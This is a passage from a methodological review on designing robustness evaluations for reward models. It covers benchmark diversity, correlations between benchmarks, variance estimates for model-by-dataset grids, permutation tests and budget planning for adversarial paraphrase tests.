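| Length | *Long-form RewardBench*, *LongRM*, *PRMB* | Missed errors in long texts | An added flaw lowers the scores of short answers but not long ones |
| Source of responses | PRISM, with 21 language models | Favouring one model's style | An attack beats one language model's answers but not another's |
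| Annotators | MultiPref, with expert and non-expert votes | Learning the mistakes of non-experts | A flipped ranking is an error by the experts' labels but not by the others' |
| Difficulty | RM-Bench | Preferring style to content | A model resists changes in formatting at the normal level but not at the hard level |
| Whose preferences count | *Personalized RewardBench* | Applying one standard to everyone | A defence reduces errors for most users but increases them for some |

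### A benchmark where the best answer depends on the user

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark in which no response is best for everyone. It has 1,097 instances, with 397 in chat, 253 in writing, 225 in reasoning and 222 in safety. For each instance, language models wrote four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. They then wrote a separate prompt for each response, designed to make that response the most suitable of the four. In an instance about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise definition for legal documents, and another asks how to explain the crime to teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

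Zhou and Li report accuracy on pairs, accuracy at picking the best of the four responses, and ranking consistency. Consistency is the share of cases in which a reward model puts the four responses in the same order for all three versions of a prompt. The table shows results, in per cent, for six of the 24 configurations they tested.

| Configuration | Pairs | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
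| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scalar | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four together | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four together | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probability of answering "yes" | 66.8 | 43.8 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring each from 1 to 10 | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring each from 1 to 10 | 52.5 | 29.2 | 42.3 |

The first two configurations are almost equally accurate, but the scalar model's rankings are far more stable. The wording of the prompt may not explain the whole gap. Zhou and Li shuffled the four responses before asking a language model to rank them, so the order of presentation could have caused some of the changes in ranking.

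High consistency is not enough either. A reward model that ignored the prompt would always give the same ranking, so it would be 100% consistent but rank only 50% of pairs correctly and pick the best response 25% of the time. Two language models trained with DPO come closer to this pattern than the scalar model does. They ranked about 55% of pairs correctly, and their consistency was 56% and 59%.

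RMGAP adds more information about how well reward models adapt to users than about which model is best. Six of its scalar models also appear in Liu and colleagues' comparison of seven benchmarks. Pair accuracy on RMGAP ranks these six in nearly the same order as their average score on the seven benchmarks (rank correlation 0.89). But even the best model picked the wrong response about half the time.

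Language models wrote the prompts and responses, all in English, and people checked a random 20% of the instances. Zhou and Li acknowledge that human-written text might produce a different ranking.

### How closely existing benchmarks agree

Liu and colleagues compared leading open reward models on RewardBench and newer benchmarks. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, average scores on the newer benchmarks did not consistently improve. They describe the correlations between benchmarks as weak and warn against judging a reward model by a single benchmark.

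The next table gives correlations with RewardBench, calculated from their published scores for the 24 reward models that came before the V2 series.

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Correlation with RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Harder questions in six domains | 0.87 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, correctness | Answers that can be checked | 0.49 |
| JudgeBench | Correctness on difficult questions | 0.42 |
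| RM-Bench | Subtle errors and differences in style | 0.39 |
| RMB | 49 kinds of everyday task | 0.05 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human preference | Votes from Chatbot Arena users | −0.03 |

For someone who already has RewardBench results, RewardBench 2 would add the least new information about how these models rank. RMB and the human votes would add the most, if their labels are reliable. QRM-Gemma-2-27B is an outlier, but leaving it out raises the two lowest correlations only to between 0.1 and 0.2.

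Correlations between benchmarks also depend on which reward models are compared. The average correlation between all seven benchmarks is 0.41 for the 24 older models, but 0.71 when the eight V2 models are included. Most of the V2 models score well on nearly all of the benchmarks, which makes the benchmarks appear more alike.

Researchers can also look for test cases on which reward models disagree. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, had language models answer 1,000 prompts and scored the answers with ten reward models. They rescaled each model's scores to between 0 and 1. For every two reward models, they selected the ten pairs of answers on which the models' score margins differed most. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the resulting 450 pairs.

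The models ranked differently in this test than on existing benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last, agreeing with the judge on 24.9% of its pairs, although it outscored the other V2 models in this test on all seven benchmarks. For the eight reward models that Liu and colleagues also tested, the rank correlation between agreement with the judge and RewardBench 2 score was −0.29.

Luo and colleagues conclude that static benchmarks may overestimate this model's robustness. The judge agreed with the model in 24.9% of its strongest disagreements with other models, which may be rare in ordinary use. This figure can't be read as an ordinary accuracy, because when two models rank a pair in opposite orders, only one can agree with the judge, so the ten agreement rates average almost exactly 50%. The result also depends on a single judge and on how the scores were rescaled, since one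 extreme score can shrink all of a model's other margins.

### Measuring diversity before running a test

Researchers can measure some kinds of diversity without testing any reward models. A common approach uses an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. To measure coverage, researchers embed the test prompts and a large reference set, such as real user requests, then calculate the share of the reference set that has a test prompt nearby. Coverage can reveal, for example, that a test contains no medical questions. It misses topics absent from the reference set and doesn't account for the responses or labels. It can also treat two prompts as duplicates when they need different answers, such as the questions about RAM and ROM in Contrast Instructions.

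Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure that needs no reference set. The user chooses a function that gives any two items a similarity, which is 1 for identical items and 0 for completely different ones. For n items, these values form a table K with n rows and n columns. The score is

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n. These are numbers that add up to 1 and show how the collection divides into distinct directions of variation. The result is an effective number of different items. Four unrelated prompts have a score of 4, and four copies of one prompt have a score of 1. With three copies and one unrelated prompt, the eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, and the score is about 1.75.

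*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduces versions of the score that give rare items more or less weight. In the last example, the version of order 0.1 gives 1.97, because it counts the single unrelated prompt almost as much as the three copies together. The version of infinite order gives 1.33, because it depends only on the largest eigenvalue and is very sensitive to duplicates.

All these scores depend on the similarity function. If it compares only topics, a dataset with one annotator and one writing style can still look diverse. The scores also don't measure quality. A collection of unrelated nonsense could score higher than a set of useful questions, and Friedman and Dieng advise measuring quality separately.

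Another useful check is for overlap with the training data. Liu and colleagues removed training pairs that shared any sequence of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. About 23% of the pairs first flagged were false alarms. A later check used sequences of 5 to 13 words, covered the responses as well as the prompts, and found no further contamination. Such checks can miss thoroughly reworded questions. They also don't detect whether the training and test responses come from the same language model and share its style.

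### How many independent datasets a collection is worth

The correlation between results shows how much datasets duplicate one another in practice. Afrin and Shihab's formula for related reward models applies to datasets too, for the following reason. Suppose k datasets give results with the same variance v, and the average correlation between them is ρ. The variance of their mean is v(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. The mean of m independent results would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives

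effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Eight datasets whose results correlate at 0.6 provide about as much information on the average result as 1.5 independent datasets (an effective number of 8/5.2). Three datasets whose results correlate at 0.1 provide as much as 2.5.

By this formula, the seven benchmarks in Liu and colleagues' comparison count as about 2.0 independent benchmarks for the 24 older reward models, and 1.3 when the V2 models are included.

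The formula makes several assumptions:

- All the results have the same variance, and researchers weight the datasets equally.
- The correlation also holds for reward models outside the test. With only a few models, the estimate of ρ can be far off.
- The average is the quantity of interest. A dataset can correlate strongly with the others and still be the only one to reveal a serious failure.
- The correlation is for the result under study. The benchmark correlations above are for ordinary accuracy, and the drops in accuracy under an attack may correlate more or less strongly.

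The diversity estimate also depends on the measure used. For the correlations between the eight datasets, the ordinary Vendi score is 3.8, while the infinite-order version is 1.5, the same as the formula gives. The ordinary score is higher because it gives more weight to small differences between datasets, which hardly affect the precision of the average.

### Why low correlation can come from noise

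A low correlation makes a dataset look informative even if its labels are worthless. Suppose researchers add a ninth dataset with random labels to the eight above. Its results would have an expected correlation of zero with those of the others, so the average correlation would fall from 0.6 to 0.47. The effective number would rise from 1.5 to 1.9, although the new dataset contains no information about the reward models.

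The effect is milder when only some of the labels are wrong. Suppose two datasets of 200 pairs each test exactly the same ability, and the reward models' true accuracy averages 75%, with a standard deviation of 4 points between models. If all the labels are right and the sampling errors are independent, the two sets of results correlate at about 0.63. If a random quarter of the labels in each dataset are wrong, the differences between models halve and the sampling error grows slightly, so the correlation falls to about 0.25. With 2,000 pairs in each dataset, the correlation would be about 0.94 with correct labels and 0.77 with a quarter of them wrong.

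Researchers can check whether noise could explain a dataset's low correlation with others by splitting the dataset into random halves and comparing the reward models' results on each half. Noise is a possible explanation if the halves barely correlate, whereas a strong correlation means the dataset is measuring something consistently.

A badly designed test can produce consistent results. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that reward models scored close to chance on a test of common-sense moral judgement. They attributed this to mismatched pairs, about half of which joined unrelated texts, and to a prompt that did not make clear what the model should look for. With properly matched pairs, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B still chose correctly only 39.4% of the time. When they also changed the prompt to state the task, its accuracy rose to 99.6%. Splitting the matched pairs in half would not have revealed the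 unclear prompt, because the prompt affected every pair.

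## How should a broad robustness evaluation be designed?

To estimate how much paraphrasing lowers the accuracy of reward models in general, researchers can test several reward models on several datasets. An average from one dataset isn't enough, because the drop may depend on the reward models, the dataset, or how a particular model handles a particular dataset. The broader test can separate these influences and show how uncertain the average is.

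### State the claim and the population

The claim being tested should specify which models and datasets are eligible and what result would count against it. "Reward models are vulnerable to paraphrasing" is too vague to test. A testable version is "Paraphrasing lowers ranking accuracy by at least 5 points on average, across open scalar reward models with up to 10 billion parameters and English preference datasets." Researchers should choose the 5-point threshold before they see any results.

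An evaluation's result can depend on which population it covers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) studied how reliably language model judges can tell other language models apart. Reliability here is the share of variation in average scores that reflects real differences between the models being judged. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, a single judge could reach a reliability of at most 0.60 when the population was nine judges, including a deliberately weak one, and at most 0.80 when it was only the six newest. Both figures are valid, each for its own population of judges.

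### Sample models by lineage and datasets by type

Researchers can list the eligible reward models, group them by base model and training data, and pick one at random from each group before taking a second from any. This avoids filling the sample with closely related models from the top of a leaderboard. They can sample datasets the same way, grouping them by the differences described in the previous section, such as task, language and source of responses.

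A second model from the same group helps measure how much related models differ, but it shouldn't count as an independent case.

### Run every attack on every combination

If researchers test one reward model on chat and another on mathematics, they can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the models or the data. A crossed design avoids this problem by testing every model on every dataset, so eight models and eight datasets give 64 combinations. Some attacks apply only to certain data, such as edits to Python programs. The overall average should exclude results from these attacks, because they would make some datasets look more difficult than others.

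Each cell needs two kinds of test. The first uses the same fixed set of inputs for every model, so researchers can compare models directly and others can repeat the test exactly. The second is a new adversarial search against each model, because a model can resist every input in the fixed set and still have weaknesses of its own, as Bukharin and colleagues found with the two Nemotron models.

The two results are most useful together:

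| | Fresh search succeeds | Fresh search fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed inputs succeed** | The model shares a known weakness | The search is too weak, since it missed inputs that work |
| **Fixed inputs fail** | The model has weaknesses of its own | The model resists the attacks tried so far |

Testing models on a fixed set of adversarial inputs takes far fewer queries than running a new search against each model. The searches in *JevAdvBench* sent about a million queries to one decision model, Jev. Sending the 5,586 inputs that survived review to another model takes about 180 times fewer. But inputs found against one model exploit that model's particular weaknesses, so using them to compare it with other models is unfair to it. A fairer fixed set would pool the inputs found against every model being compared.

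Researchers also need to check that an altered input still has the same right answer. The review in *JevAdvBench* discarded 28% of the candidates, including 81% of the newly written answer options. It then applied stricter criteria to inputs that had fooled at least one model. This removes doubtful successes but keeps equally doubtful failures, so it can make the attack success rate too low. A review can avoid this bias by applying the same criteria to all inputs, with reviewers unaware of which attacks succeeded.

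Some rankings may change without any attack, especially when a generative reward model gives different verdicts on the same input. Repeating unchanged inputs measures this background rate, which was 0.17% for Jev. Each repetition must produce a new answer. When Anand first sent repeated requests to judges, 99.8% of the requests returned a stored copy of the earlier answer, which would have made every judge look perfectly consistent.

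### Hold out whole datasets and attack families

Researchers usually adjust an attack or a defence until it works on the data they have. To find out whether it works elsewhere, they need to test it on datasets they did not use for these adjustments. A random 20% of the same dataset is not enough, because it has the same topics, annotators and formatting artefacts as the other 80%.

Le and colleagues followed this rule when they tested reward models on unfamiliar datasets, using no examples from those datasets for training, labelling or tuning. They also subtracted any loss on the original dataset from the gain on the new one, measuring both against the small model that supplied the labels. In the Llama experiments that used HelpSteer3 as training data, SEAM gained 10.0 points on Anthropic Helpful but lost 15.7 on HelpSteer3, so its net score was −5.7.

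An evaluation needs to hold out whole families of attacks, since two ways of misspelling a word test almost the same thing. For example, HARVE, a method that Liu and colleagues published with RewardHackBench, edits a reward model's final scoring layer to make it less sensitive to three or four chosen kinds of flaw. Across eight reward models, it raised the share of pairs ranked correctly by 15 to 36 percentage points for the chosen flaws. For the other flaws in the benchmark, the change was between −2 and +4 points. Testing only on new examples of the chosen flaws would have made the improvement look much broader than it was.

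Policy training can also serve as a held-out attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* trained Llama-3.1-8B policies with an ordinary reward model and with one that had gone through the paper's combined adversarial training, which did not include policy training among its attacks. A language model judge slightly favoured the policy trained with the adversarially trained reward model, preferring it in about 46% of comparisons and the other policy in 40% to 43%, with the rest tied.

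### How precise is the average?

The drop in one cell differs from the overall average for four reasons. Some models are more vulnerable than others, some datasets are harder than others, some models have particular trouble with particular datasets (an interaction), and each cell contains only a sample of items. If researchers draw m models and d datasets at random and test n items per dataset, the variance of the average drop is

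variance = V_model / m + V_dataset / d + V_interaction / (m · d) + V_item / (m · d · n)

where each V is the variance from one of these sources. The standard error is the square root of the total.

As an invented example, suppose the standard deviations are 6 points between models, 8 between datasets, 5 for the interaction and 45 between items. The standard deviation between items is large because a single pair contributes a drop of 100 points if its ranking goes from right to wrong, −100 if it goes from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. If 17% of pairs go from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, the standard deviation is about 45 points.

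With eight models and 1,000 items from one dataset, the variance is 36/8 + 64/1 + 25/8 + 2,025/8,000 ≈ 71.9, so the standard error is 8.5 points. The table compares this design with others.

| Models | Datasets | Items per dataset | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1,000 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 100,000 | 8.5 |
| 16 | 1 | 1,000 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 2 | 500 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 8 | 125 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 8 | 25 | 3.8 |

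Using 100 times as many items from the same dataset barely reduces the standard error, because the dataset term in the variance stays at 64. Spreading the original 1,000 items over eight datasets cuts the standard error by more than half.

Anand found the same pattern in real judgements. On another set of chat prompts, AlpacaEval 2, one judge needed 153 items to match the reliability of two judges with 30 items each. Adding items can't correct for a judge's tendency to favour certain language models, or for the peculiarities of a single dataset.

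The formula assumes that item errors are independent, but all the models score the same items, and a paraphrase that misleads one model may mislead others. In the extreme case where an item affects every model equally, the last term becomes V_item / (d · n). The standard error is then 8.6 points for 1,000 items from one dataset and 3.9 points for 125 items from each of eight, so the comparison hardly changes. The formula also assumes that the datasets are independent, so overlapping datasets would give less precision.

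### Estimating the variances from a real grid

Researchers can estimate these variances from a complete grid of results. They first subtract the model and dataset averages from each cell, adding back the overall average, and calculate the variance of what remains. This residual variance combines the interaction with item error. Then

V_dataset ≈ variance of the dataset averages − residual variance / m

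V_model ≈ variance of the model averages − residual variance / d

The residual variance is the sum of the squared remainders divided by (m − 1)(d − 1). *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) uses this kind of analysis for a grid in which seven language models scored the same material. For a complete and balanced grid, the estimates match those from restricted maximum likelihood, a standard method for estimating variances. If the datasets differ in size, a mixed-effects model can handle the imbalance. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) uses one for search models, with queries grouped by dataset.

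*Preference Instability in Reward Models* tests paraphrases on four reward models, each on both of two datasets. Applying the formulas to the share of correct rankings that flipped gives standard deviations of about 10 percentage points between models, 8 between datasets and 10 for the residual. But with only two datasets, the between-dataset estimate is so uncertain that the true value could be zero.

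Even eight datasets give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between datasets. If their averages had a standard deviation of 8 points, with little error in each average, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from about 5 to 16 points. Researchers should therefore also report the uncertainty in their variance estimates.

Averaging over more models and datasets also can't remove the effect of choices that stay the same, such as the judge or the model that writes the paraphrases. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends varying such choices or reporting how sensitive the result is to them. For a reward model study, this could mean repeating part of the evaluation with another judge and another paraphrasing model.

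### Separating the base model, training data and test data

Comparing public reward models shows how much their robustness differs but not why, because the models usually differ in both base model and training data. To separate these causes, researchers have to train their own reward models, one for each combination of several base models and several datasets, and attack each one on held-out pairs from every dataset.

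The following invented example gives the drop in accuracy, in points, under the same attack for two base models (A and B) and two datasets (X and Y).

| Base model | Training data | Tested on X | Tested on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 6 | 14 |
| A | Y | 12 | 8 |
| B | X | 8 | 16 |
| B | Y | 14 | 10 |

The drop depends most on whether the training and test data match, averaging 8 points when they do and 14 when they don't. Base model B always loses 2 points more than A. The average drop is 10 points when testing on X and 12 when testing on Y. It is 11 points for both training datasets.

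A researcher who trained only base model A on dataset X would see the drop rise from 6 points on X to 14 on Y. Only 2 of the 8 extra points come from Y itself, and the other 6 come from testing the model on unfamiliar data. The researcher might therefore wrongly conclude that Y is much harder.

Each combination of base model and training dataset needs several training runs with different random seeds, because reward models trained in the same way can disagree on unusual inputs. Three base models, three training datasets and three seeds would require 27 runs. The training datasets should also be the same size, or an effect of size could be mistaken for an effect of content.

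Le and colleagues ran an experiment with a similar structure and three seeds, but measured only ordinary accuracy. Adding an attack would show whether the transfer gaps they found also apply to robustness. To test a defence, researchers can train every model with and without it, which doubles the number of runs.

### Testing one model under many perturbations

Reward Auditor, the framework of Zang and colleagues, offers a careful way to analyse a single cell. It tests whether a perturbation lowers a reward model's confidence in the correct ranking by more than chance would explain. The procedure is a paired permutation test:

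1. For each pair, calculate the reward model's confidence before the perturbation minus its confidence afterwards.
2. Divide the average difference by its standard error, which gives a test statistic t.
3. Randomly reverse the signs of the differences and recalculate t. If the perturbation had no systematic effect, gains and losses of the same size should be equally likely, so these reversals should make no difference on average.
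4. Repeat this B times and count how often the new t is at least as large as the original. If this happens c times, the p-value is (c + 1) / (B + 1).

Suppose confidence falls for all ten pairs. If each pair's confidence were independently as likely to rise as to fall, all ten would fall only once in 1,024 attempts on average, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Reward Auditor also reports the paired effect size introduced earlier, because a loss can be statistically significant but small. It classifies a model as unsuitable only if the loss is statistically significant and the effect size is above a limit the user chooses.

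Effect sizes may reveal more than accuracy does. Zang and colleagues used ten reward models to train policies in an ordinary and a perturbed environment. The larger a reward model's effect size, the worse its perturbed policy tended to do against its ordinary one (rank correlation −0.88). The change in accuracy was a poor predictor (correlation −0.26). The comparison favours the researchers' own measure, because they used it to pick five low-risk and five high-risk models, but the result is still a good reason to save every score.

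Testing many perturbations produces false alarms. If none of ten perturbations had an effect, ten independent tests at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. Reward Auditor uses a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false alarms among its significant results. The standard procedure sorts the p-values from L tests from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most 0.05 · k / L. It then counts the first k results as significant.

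Suppose the four smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.2. The limits for the first four are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so the first three results are significant. Reward Auditor's version divides each limit by the estimated probability that the perturbation has no effect. If that probability were 0.5 for these four, the fourth limit would be 0.04 and all four results would be significant. This makes the test more sensitive to groups of perturbations that often cause losses.

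A significance test on one dataset does not account for differences between datasets. The t statistic equals the effect size multiplied by the square root of the number of pairs, so an effect size of 0.05 gives t = 0.5 with 100 pairs and t = 5 with 10,000. A highly significant result may therefore reflect only a small effect measured very precisely on one dataset.

Zang and colleagues repeated their analysis on other benchmarks. On chat data, more models had significant losses on RewardBench than on RM-Bench under almost every perturbation. But they analysed each benchmark separately and did not estimate the average loss across benchmarks or its uncertainty.

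Researchers can apply the same sign-reversal test across datasets by treating each dataset's average drop as one observation. With d datasets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2^d. For one dataset, this minimum is 0.5, however many pairs the dataset contains. It falls to 0.063 with four datasets and 0.031 with five, so a result at the 5% level requires at least five datasets.

### Three objections

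One counterexample is enough for researchers who only want to prove that a weakness exists or refute a claim of complete robustness. They would do better to check that example carefully than to test a large grid of models and datasets. A grid is necessary when the claim is about reward models in general or about which of two models is safer.

**A broader evaluation weakens each attack.** A fixed search budget spread over 64 cells leaves less for each cell. This is a serious drawback, given how much the size of the budget affected the Waterloo researchers' results.

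By the variance formula, cutting the items in the invented example from 125 to 25 per dataset raises the standard error only from 3.6 to 3.8 points, or to 4.8 if items affect every model equally. It also frees 80% of the budget for longer searches on the remaining items. Researchers can also report the success rate at several search budgets to show whether the rate was still rising when the search stopped.

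**Averages hide the worst case**, such as GRM-Llama-3.2's poor result on missing caveats in RewardHackBench. If an attacker can choose the kind of input, the lowest score matters more than the average.

However, the worst result in a grid is partly due to chance. With 125 items per cell, each cell's drop has a standard error of about 4 points. If all 64 cells had the same true drop, the largest observed drop would still be about 9 points above the average. With 25 items per cell, it would be about 21 points above. Researchers should therefore repeat the test in the worst cell with new items and report both results. Even then, an untested dataset could show a larger drop.

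### Report the grid, the average and the worst cell

A broad evaluation should report the result for every combination of model, dataset and attack. Readers can then calculate the average for the models or datasets they care about, and other researchers can combine the results with their own.

The standard error of the average should account for differences between models and datasets. Researchers should also report how much results vary across individual combinations of model and dataset, because they can differ widely even when the average is precise. Suppose the average drop is 12 points in the design with eight models, eight datasets and 125 items from each. Treating the variances as known, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 5 to 19 points, but the drop for a new model on a new dataset could plausibly be anywhere from −11 to 35 points. The wider range is more relevant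 to a developer who uses one reward model on one kind of data.

The report should name the worst cell and give its results on the original and new items. A drop much larger than the others may also be a sign of a fault in the test, such as paraphrases that changed the meaning.

### How close existing studies come

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* comes closest to the full design, but two of its four models belong to the same Skywork series, and its two datasets are too few to show how much results vary between datasets. The table compares it with other studies that cover part of the design.

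| Study | Models | Test data | Fresh search against each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | 4 | 2 datasets | Yes, for paraphrases |
| Zang and colleagues | 26 | 3 benchmarks, with only some subjects in each | No, 10 fixed perturbations |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 | 1 benchmark with 13 kinds of flaw | No, fixed pairs |
| Bukharin and colleagues | 3 | 1 set of prompts | Yes |
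| *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* | 7 versions of one model | 1 benchmark | Yes, for 3 of 4 attacks |

None of these studies tests many unrelated reward models on several datasets with a new search for attacks on each model-dataset pair. Their results can't simply be pooled to cover the missing pairs, because the studies use different attacks and measures of success.

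### A version for a small group

A small group could test four reward models on six datasets, with 100 pairs from each dataset. RewardHackBench includes models from five families, so the group could pick four models from different families, after checking that they don't share training data. The datasets might cover general chat, safety, checkable mathematics or code, long answers, a language other than English, and conversations with many language models. The group can tune its paraphrasing instructions and search settings on a seventh dataset that it leaves out of the results.

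Testing three fixed perturbations would require about 19,000 scores, counting both responses in each pair and the unaltered versions. Computing these scores with an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 20 minutes on one machine, at the speed Malik and colleagues reported for RewardBench 2, which has roughly 7,500 responses.

The fresh search could use 25 pairs in each of the 24 cells. With 1,000 candidates per pair, this requires 600,000 scores, which would take about 11 hours at the same speed, plus the time to generate the candidates. A search as large as the Waterloo researchers', which allowed about 131,000 candidates per response, could take nearly two months. The group could run the larger search on a few randomly chosen pairs to see how many successes the shorter search misses.

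People should check about 30 altered pairs from each dataset, or 180 in total, without knowing how the reward models scored them. They should also check a sample of the successful attacks and an equal number of failed ones.

If the group can train models, it could run a small version of the controlled experiment with two base models, two training datasets and two seeds, for a total of eight training runs. Le and colleagues reduced the computing resources needed for training by using LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters.

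With the invented variances from earlier, the fixed tests would have a standard error of 4.6 points. If the budget is still too large, the group should cut pairs before datasets. Halving the pairs to 50 per dataset would raise the standard error to 4.7 points, while halving the datasets to three would raise it to 5.8.
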